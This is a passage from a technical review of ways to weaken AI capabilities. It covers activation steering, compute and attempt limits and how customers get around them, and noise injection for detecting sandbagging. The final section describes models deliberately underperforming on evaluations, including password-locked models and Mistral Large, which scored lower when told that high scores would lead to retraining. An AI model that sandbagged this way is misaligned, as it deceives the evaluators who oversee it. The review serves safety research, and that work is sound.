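where Var(*M*) is the variance of *M* over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small dose quadruples the damage, as it does for weight noise. Here the linear term is zero because the model already fits its training data perfectly, so its loss is at a minimum. The formula relies on this perfect fit, but not on the assumption that concepts are separate sets of tokens. It soon underestimates the damage. In the invented example, it predicts a rise of 0.06 at α = 1, where the true rise is 0.09, and 0.24 at α = 2, where the true rise is 0.53.

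Steering can improve a model's performance on a single task, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that it always harms overall performance. Their conclusion follows for the average loss of a perfectly trained model. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics and common-sense questions rose with the steering strength α and started to fall only at α = 0.5, the largest value in the experiment. Llama-3.2-1B is an ordinary model, with no hidden ability that would explain the rise.

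At very large α, the loss keeps growing in the simplified model but levels off in a real transformer. A transformer normalises its activations before it computes the final logits, so once α*v* is much larger than everything else, only the direction of *v* matters, and the model gives the same token probabilities whatever the prompt. This follows from the normalisation and from applying the vector at every position in the text, without any assumption about concepts or training.

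Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, with 9 million to 8 billion weights, and 12 concepts. On a million tokens of web text, loss was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large values of α. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but less so for difficult concepts such as lying and for vectors added in early layers.

Some of the irregularity came from the language model that judged whether each output expressed the concept. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. Giving the judge more precise instructions largely removed the peak.

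### Traits that rise and then fall

In most of these tests, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Stricter scoring changes the shape of the curve. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. They used coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

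As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, continued to benefit from stronger steering.

This is compatible with the S-shaped curve, because the share of joyful words can keep rising until the output contains nothing else and no longer works as a joyful answer. A falling trait score may therefore mean that the model can no longer write well enough to express the trait.

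Steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when Bas and Novak asked for the same traits in the prompt. The steered averages seem to include coefficients well past the peak, so they probably overstate the damage from steering at a well-chosen coefficient.

Steering did better with dispositions than with knowledge. It scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 on public figures, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak infer that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. If they are right, steering is better suited to making a model less willing to hack than to making it worse at hacking, and a milder variant needs to be worse at hacking. They also write that personality traits peak lower than stock characters such as pirates, which is not entirely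 consistent with their average scores, where personality traits are 24 points higher.

### What the useful dose costs in skill

Steering can reduce a model's capability while its text stays mostly coherent, so checking coherence alone can miss the loss. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes from users and then steered it back towards honesty. For each steering method, they chose the layer and coefficient that produced the most honesty while keeping at least 90% of the original coherence. At that setting, adding a fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, and the scores collapsed at higher coefficients.

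In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B to comply with requests that it would normally refuse. When plain vector addition succeeded on 30–40% of the requests, the model had lost 10–20% of its performance on a set of short benchmarks. Steering that succeeded on most requests would presumably have reduced performance further.

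*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found smaller losses. The largest change in accuracy was typically below 5%, although MMLU accuracy changed by 8.5 points in one model and 12.3 in another. One model with no change on MMLU had scored 22% before steering, no better than guessing.

The loss of capability also depends on the concept. *Deep Noir* (2026) reports that steering towards or away from a sentiment changed MMLU accuracy by at most 4%, while steering related to spam lowered it by 10% in Mistral-7B. The same spam steering lowered accuracy by 9.5% in a small Llama model and raised it by 8.5% in a small OLMo model. The test used 200 questions and the small models were close to guessing, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

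Steering can also degrade abilities unevenly. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument by its logical form, whether or not its conclusion is believable. Fluency stayed largely intact at the best coefficients, about 0.4 to 0.6, and became markedly worse only from 0.8. But performance on factual tasks fell sharply as the steering suppressed meaning, while formal logic often held up better. The vector damaged the abilities closest to what it was meant to suppress. This pattern is more useful for a milder variant than the indiscriminate damage from noise.

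These results are hard to compare because α has a different scale in each experiment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plots the drop in performance on MMLU, mathematics and language tests against both steering strength and how strongly the steered concept appears in the output. With the second measure, readers can compare two methods at the same intended effect, even if their coefficients use different units.

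### The same dose in a chat and in an agent

The theory implies that the midpoint depends on the context. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested whether a coefficient chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, calling software tools over several turns. Pinto ran about 200 prompts in both settings at a range of doses and fitted a four-parameter logistic to each set of results. The table shows the midpoints for steering that induces a behaviour.

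| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent midpoint relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

If each curve had a slope of 4, as in the two-token example, a developer who used the chat midpoint to get half of the full effect would get about 32% of it in the Llama agent and 87% in the Qwen2.5-7B agent. The errors are in opposite directions, so no single correction would work for both.

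The evidence for a lower midpoint in agents is stronger than the evidence for a higher one. Llama is the only model with a reliable upward shift, and the confidence interval for that shift included zero (−0.03 to 1.59) when Pinto applied a stricter rule for including doses. The downward shifts in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma are large compared with their uncertainty.

Pinto also tested some simple explanations for the shifts. The agents' activations were 9–14% shorter in all five comparisons, which makes the same vector a larger push relative to them. But this would lower the midpoint in every model, so it cannot explain the rise in Llama. How far the activations pointed along the steering direction before steering did not explain the shifts either.

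The ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat varied with the dose, from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama and from 0.84 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B. A comparison at one dose would have hidden this variation, and could have made either model seem more or less responsive as an agent than in chat, depending on the dose chosen.

Pinto's largest upward shift came from a bad curve fit. In OLMo-2-7B, the fitted midpoint rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent. The agent's response reached 0.995 at dose 30 and then dropped to about zero at dose 43, while the share of coherent outputs fell from 23% to 1%. A four-parameter logistic cannot both rise and fall, so the fitted curve captured only the drop, and its midpoint was between those two doses, at a dose Pinto had not tested. Using the dose where the response first crossed one half as the midpoint gave a shift of −3.6 instead of +20.4. Pinto excluded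 the +20.4 shift under a rule fixed in advance, although it would have supported the claim that midpoints can move in both directions.

### Forecasting the dose

A developer who could predict the midpoint from a model's properties would not need a full set of measurements for each new setting. Pinto found a measure that ranked the shifts perfectly in four models and then in five. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a forecast that its midpoint would be higher in the agent than in chat, with a larger normalised shift than Llama's. The midpoint was 38% lower in the agent, and Pinto reported that the forecast had failed. The perfect ranking of four models was weak evidence, since a random ordering would match it one time in 24.

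Values of α are also hard to compare between models. The highest dose was 4,096 for Gemma and between 13 and 77 for the other models. Dividing each chat midpoint by the typical length of the model's activations reduced the spread between models from 479-fold to about 22-fold, but a developer still could not apply one model's dose to another.

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how widely a vector separates texts with and without the concept and how well it steers (*r* = −0.045). The number of examples used to build the vector mattered more. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. Averaging over more texts presumably removes accidental differences that lower quality without strengthening the trait.

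In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to use geometry to predict how strong steering must be to change a model's behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into thousands of directions called features, many of which match recognisable concepts. In each experiment, they took 75 to 300 features and looked for the smallest coefficient for each that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many others pointing in similar directions tended to need smaller coefficients.

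The rank correlation was strongest in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ranking. It was −0.29 at the same layer number in the 2-billion-weight version and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. The geometry explained almost none of the variation in the size of the coefficient, partly because Khan and colleagues tried only eight values above zero. The geometry can therefore help in choosing which features to try first, but not in choosing how large a coefficient to use.

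The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, only 3% of features failed to reach the threshold at layer 20, but 46% failed at layer 36, even at the highest coefficient. The correlation with geometry was also weaker at layer 36. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation strengthened from layer 20 to layer 22 but disappeared at layer 24, where many outputs became incoherent.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one feature also activates others that point in similar directions, which can strengthen the intended behaviour. But some of these others may be unrelated to that behaviour, so the features that need the smallest α could also do the most damage to other abilities per unit of α. Khan and colleagues did not measure this damage, and a developer choosing a feature would need to know both the damage it does and the α it needs.

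### Steering with less damage

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activations. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates them without changing their length. Benchmark accuracy stayed mostly stable at every angle, except for a drop between 160° and 280° in Qwen2.5-3B. But Nguyen and colleagues found that this method succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests in Gemma-2-9B, so it may preserve accuracy partly because it has little effect.

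Their own method, COAST, also preserves length. For a chosen amount of movement towards the target, it looks for the new activation *x* that minimises

$$D = (x-a)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,(x-a)$$

where *a* is the original activation and Σ is a matrix calculated from the model's activations on ordinary text. A change counts as more damaging if it lies along directions that the model uses heavily. If every direction were equally important, the best solution would be a direct rotation towards the target, a method known as Slerp.

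At equal steering success, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain addition. Its advantage over Slerp was small. On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over all steering strengths, COAST had 54.8% steering success and 60.4% benchmark accuracy, compared with 52.7% and 60.1% for Slerp. On Qwen2.5-14B, Slerp did slightly better on both measures. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving length rather than from COAST's more elaborate measure of damage.

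Nguyen and colleagues also propose using *D* to predict lost capability, because its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. Each correlation covers one model at different steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases *D* and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure that increases with steering strength would have produced a similar correlation. A better test would be whether *D* can predict which of two vectors reduces capability more at the same level of steering success.

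Herbster and colleagues reduce damage by steering only some tokens. They train a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations and intervene only when an activation falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One version moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations close to it barely move.

Reflection preserved benchmark scores best, and in long conversations it caused much less repetition than adding a fixed vector. The fixed-target version also worked well in most tests, but it lowered Llama's scores when used to steer toward honesty. Activations from ordinary exam questions fell on or near the dishonest side, so the method steered the model even when it wasn't being dishonest.

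## Limits on thinking tokens, time and attempts

Noise, rounding, pruning and steering change the numbers inside a model. A developer can instead limit how much computation the model may use. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents repeatedly run commands and correct mistakes, so both can fail at tasks they would have solved with more time.

Developers and testers use four such limits. A cap on reasoning tokens limits the thinking before each answer. A cap on total tokens or spending ends the whole task when it is reached, however many answers the task has involved. A time limit ends the task after a set number of hours, and a limit on attempts restricts how many times the user can start again. The intervention gets stronger as the budget shrinks, and researchers usually plot scores against the budget, so stronger interventions appear further to the left.

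### Reasoning tokens per answer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an early controlled test of forcing a model to shorten or lengthen its reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then varied only how long the model reasoned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that once the model exceeds the limit, software inserts a marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen the reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or only two more problems out of 30, before the score levelled off.

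Commercial models usually let users choose among effort settings instead of setting an exact cap. Choosing a lower setting can reduce scores only slightly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reports a best score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leads OpenAI reports over a competing model imply a score of about 51.9 at medium effort, so scores have nearly leveled off at that setting.

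Effort mattered much more in one version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six settings and two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction).

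| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

From medium effort upward, the Standard scores rise by 16, 5 and then 3 points, which fits the levelling off that ARC Prize describes as typical in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The scores don't follow this pattern below medium, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize gives no explanation or margin of error. Someone who had tested only low and maximum effort would have expected an even lower score with no reasoning.

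The maximum effort setting cost the least in both harnesses, presumably because a model that plans less wastes more moves. Limiting the reasoning per answer can therefore increase the total computation on a task.

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better, with fewer output tokens, when it kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. A token count therefore doesn't fully describe how strict a compute limit is, because much depends on what the model can remember between answers.

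### When less reasoning raises the score

A cap on reasoning length can improve performance if long reasoning leads a model to wrong answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to cause this. In the simplest, the model was told about two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always 2, but the prompt also included up to five irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code.

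Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with little or no reasoning, even though the questions contained distracting math or code. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with math distractions and about 80% with code. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor of real grades (a correlation of 0.73), and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model examples with known grades largely corrected this.

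Results differed for other models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 did better on the code version with more reasoning. Opus 4's accuracy on logic puzzles rose, fell and recovered as the requested reasoning budget grew. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests did not decline.

The largest drop that Gema and colleagues report is weak evidence that a cap would help. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. Gema and colleagues set no length for these answers. They sampled five for each question and ranked them by length, and an answer may have been long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. Cutting it short would not then have produced the right answer. When they requested a particular budget, R1 showed no such decline. The budget was only an instruction in the prompt, which the models followed loosely, so the experiments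 did not test a forced stop.

### Total tokens per task

More computation clearly helps models with hacking, the capability a developer would most want a cap to limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

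AISI found a similar curve on two simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, without a plateau. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's initial tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version leveled off on the 32-step network, but only after it had completed most of the steps.

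These averages rise smoothly, even though success in a single run is sudden, because different tasks need different budgets. If those budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget adds the same share of tasks. For a developer worried about one particular attack, the risk therefore rises sharply at roughly the budget that attack requires, even if the curve for hacking as a whole is smooth.

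McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with far larger budgets than usual. The last column below shows their average gains converted to gains per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the score is linear in the logarithm of the budget.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
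| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues write that both software tests show little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because they raised the budget by only 37%. Its scores rise nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench does saturate for every model within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens without feedback. The FrontierMath result comes from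 only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues credit a run with its best submission so far, so their curves can never fall and could not have shown that longer work was harmful. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores dropped on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. This is another case in which stopping earlier could have helped, although it does not replicate Gema and colleagues' experiments.

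A spending cap may also affect attack and defence differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the two by calculating what finished runs would have scored under a lower budget. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, more spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost. If a cap removed hacking ability first, that would be useful for a milder variant, but the two benchmarks may differ in length and difficulty as well as purpose. Cutting a finished run short also gives the model no chance to adapt to a smaller budget.

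### Why long tasks fail first

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, models how an AI model's success rate changes with task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do the task. It fits a logistic curve of the same form as the dose-response formula, with task length in place of the dose, a ceiling of 100% and a floor of zero. The curve's midpoint, called the model's 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

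On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the slope:

$$h=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx 0.58$$

The curve is therefore shallow, with success rates falling from about 71% on one-hour tasks to about 43% on eight-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks.

Errors accumulating over many steps explain part of the decline, but a constant chance of error per minute would produce a differently shaped curve. With the same 50% horizon, success would stay above 80% for tasks of up to 93 minutes, then fall to 3% at 24 hours. Opus 4.5 fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones than a constant error rate would predict, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

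A token cap makes long tasks harder still. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed. This minimum rises as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so the longest tasks are the first to become impossible when the budget shrinks. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed AISI's 32-step network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

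AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks is about 14 hours with 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million. Cutting the budget by 95% shortened the horizon by about 86%. If the token limit had been the only cause of failure, the power law would imply a reduction of at least 95%, so some of the longer tasks must have failed for other reasons even with the larger budget.

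Newer models can do more under the same token cap. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from additional tokens. A cap that holds one model at a chosen level will therefore probably let its successor exceed that level, even though it may keep the successor further below its full ability.

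### Repeated attempts

A limit on each attempt loses much of its force if the user can keep trying. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts only help someone who can tell which one succeeded. An attacker usually can, because an exploit either gives access or does not. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not.

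The calculation also assumes that each attempt at the given task has a 5% chance of success. A 5% average could instead come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, and more attempts would not help that model. Real sets of tasks fall between these extremes. The model solves the easier tasks in the first few attempts and the harder ones remain, so each further attempt adds less. This is consistent with work cited in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), which found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

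Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, compare one fixed budget with many attempts. Their benchmark has 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Under the standard rules, a model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

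Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts their total cost at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
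| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Longer attempts seem to have helped more than repeated ones, because every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300. Astra also solved conjecture 1 for $405 in the standard run, which was meant to stop attempts at $300. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software used those of a cheaper model, and attempts could cost over $500. Adamczewski and Bloom later removed that solution from the official score.

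Repeated attempts failed on most of the other conjectures. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of them, two to five on each, and solved none. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 1 in 7,000. Some of the conjectures may still have been within reach of other AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved by someone, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

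Conjecture 74 shows how repeated attempts can compensate for a lower spending limit. A $100 limit would have stopped four of its six successful attempts, leaving a success rate of one in three. Three such attempts would give a 70% chance of at least one success, if they were independent. The average cost of a success would rise from $159 to about $265, because the user would also pay for the failures. These figures don't account for Astra possibly working faster if it were told about the limit.

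A token cap can make success more expensive without preventing it. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that as the token budget grows, the cost per success on hard hacking tasks first falls, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. A cap well below the budget where that cost is lowest makes each success more expensive for an attacker, while a cap near that budget could save the attacker money by ending hopeless runs sooner.

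The 72-hour limit hardly mattered. Most of Astra's successful attempts cost around $15 an hour, so $300 paid for about 20 hours. Only one success, the $1,384 disproof of conjecture 1, took longer than 72 hours.

### Who can get around each limit

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can remove these limits, because they are imposed by the software that runs the model. Training a model under a token cap might have a more lasting effect. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small open-weight models on mathematics, and in separate runs on 104 kinds of automatically generated reasoning problem, while cutting off their answers at between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The models became more accurate within the cap but less able to benefit from more tokens later. Further training might restore that ability.

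Limits are more useful when customers can reach a model only through its developer's servers. Even then, a cap on reasoning per answer is weak because customers can split a problem into several questions. Astra's results suggest that restricting what the model remembers between answers would be more effective. Customers can replace some of that memory by saving summaries themselves, just as compaction uses summaries to let an agent continue beyond its normal context length.

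Under a time limit, customers can still run many copies of a model at once. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer it has to operate. Breaking into a network is such a task, so a time limit could restrict a long intrusion more than it restricts a search for one correct answer. The limit's effect also depends on the speed of the software. On games that Astra solved with both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and its runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall.

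A limit on attempts fails if customers can open new accounts or present the same task as a new one. A cap on total tokens is the best of the four, provided the developer counts tokens per customer rather than per conversation, so that long attempts and repeated short ones use up the same allowance. It would restrict long hacking tasks by people with one account and little money. It would do little against a well-funded group, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A cap low enough to stop runs of that length would also stop a programmer whose legitimate work takes as many tokens.

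## Noise that raises the score: detecting sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer might arrange it to avoid regulation, or a model might do it to avoid further training. Noise mostly lowers an ordinary model's score, but it might raise a sandbagging model's score if it disrupts the mechanism suppressing performance before it damages the skill.

Developers who build a milder variant of a model need a test for sandbagging, because a variant that still has a hazardous ability but doesn't show it can score as low as one that has lost the ability.

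### Password-locked models

To check a detection method, researchers need models with a hidden ability that they can switch on at will. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced such models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned each model on good answers to questions surrounded by the password and on a much weaker model's answers to questions without it. For mathematics, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to imitate Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many, unless the password was present.

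They then tried to restore the ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each demonstration teaches the model only a single letter. Restoring one ability could also restore others, including some protected by different passwords.

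The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which often made mistakes, the models stayed below their full performance no matter how many they saw. If examiners had only poor demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad ones, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor.

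This kind of lock is therefore weak against anyone who can write one good answer. Milder variants of a model may have the same weakness. An obvious way to make one is to fine-tune the model to imitate a weaker model, which is also half of the training used to make a password lock, so much of the original ability might survive and return after very little training.

Examiners can't always write good answers to use as demonstrations, especially if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own. Adding noise requires only access to the weights and a test with an answer key.

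### The noise sweep and the improvement ratio

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed noise as a test for sandbagging. They add Gaussian noise to a model's weights and raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing new noise at each step. They stop at 0.01 because the models they tried became incoherent beyond it. Each sweep produces 100 noisy copies of the model, and a full test consists of five sweeps with different seeds, or 500 copies.

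They summarise each sweep by its improvement ratio,

$$\varphi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score of any noisy copy. The result of the test is the largest of the five ratios. For most combinations of model and benchmark, Tice and colleagues repeated the whole test five times and averaged the results.

For some experiments they used a faster method that adds noise through LoRA adapters. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, which share an inner dimension *r*, here 8. Tice and colleagues put noise with standard deviation σ<sub>LoRA</sub> into both thin matrices and set

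$$\sigma_{\text{LoRA}} = r^{1/4}\sqrt{\sigma}$$

to match plain noise of strength σ. They call the two methods mathematically equivalent, but the derivation relies on an assumed scaling. Each entry in the product of the two noise matrices is a sum of *r* terms, so its standard deviation is √*r* σ<sub>LoRA</sub>², which equals *r*σ, or 8σ. Unless the software also shrinks the adapter's output, the nominal σ understates the dose eightfold. The better evidence is a direct comparison on Llama-3-8B, in which the two methods gave overlapping curves.

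### Three kinds of sandbagging

Tice and colleagues tested models that sandbagged for three reasons. Some received a prompt instructing them to answer badly. Two were password-locked models, which they ran without the password. The last was Mistral Large, which had roughly 120 billion weights and received no instruction to underperform.

Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large to do its best, but also gave it notes from a fictional developers' meeting. According to the notes, if the model scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would train it to forget the subject. The model then received one school mathematics problem from GSM8K. In the control version, the developers would not deploy the model if it scored *below* 95%. The set-up was adapted from an earlier experiment in which several commercial models had sandbagged.

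The table shows some of the results. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The last column gives the ratio for the same model when it had no reason to sandbag.

| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, sandbagging | Ratio, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Instruction | 2.48 | 1.05 |
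| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | AI2 | Instruction | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Instruction | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AI2 | Instruction | 2.74 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Instruction | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | Instruction | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
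| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Developers' notes | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The sandbagging model had the higher ratio in every comparison Tice and colleagues made. Without added noise, Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems, but two noisy copies of it solved all 30.

A simple classifier given only the improvement ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models excluded from its training data, while a linear classifier reached 87%. Tice and colleagues conclude that an examiner can recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone, without comparing the model to a version that is not sandbagging.

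### The best of 500 runs

Luck inflates the improvement ratio because the ratio compares a single score with the best of many. The inflation is largest when the baseline score is low, as it is by design in sandbagging models. Suppose noise has no effect on a model's ability, and the model has a 2% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The best score in 500 independent runs would typically be 7%, a ratio of 3.5. For a model with a 60% chance on each question, the best score would be about 74%, a ratio of only 1.2.

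Real noisy copies vary less than this, because a little noise leaves most answers unchanged. In the multiple-choice tests, the ordinary models' ratios were all below 1.08. But these models are a poor control, because no score can exceed 100% and so the ratio can't exceed 1/*b*. A model that starts at 90%, for example, can't have a ratio above 1.11. A naturally weak model that starts from the same score as the sandbagging one would be a fairer control.

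Tice and colleagues also tried up to 100 seeds at one value of σ for three combinations of model and test. The best score kept rising with the number of seeds, and they suggest that more sampling could recover a model's full performance. But the best of 100 scores can never be lower than the best of any 10 of them, so some of this rise would appear without any recovery. An examiner could distinguish recovery from chance by testing the best copy on fresh questions.

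Luck is a less plausible explanation for large rises from a moderate baseline. If Mistral-7B scored 25% on WMDP when told to sandbag, its ratio of 2.48 would mean the best noisy copy scored 62%. With 100 questions, the best of 500 runs that differed only by chance would usually score below 40%.
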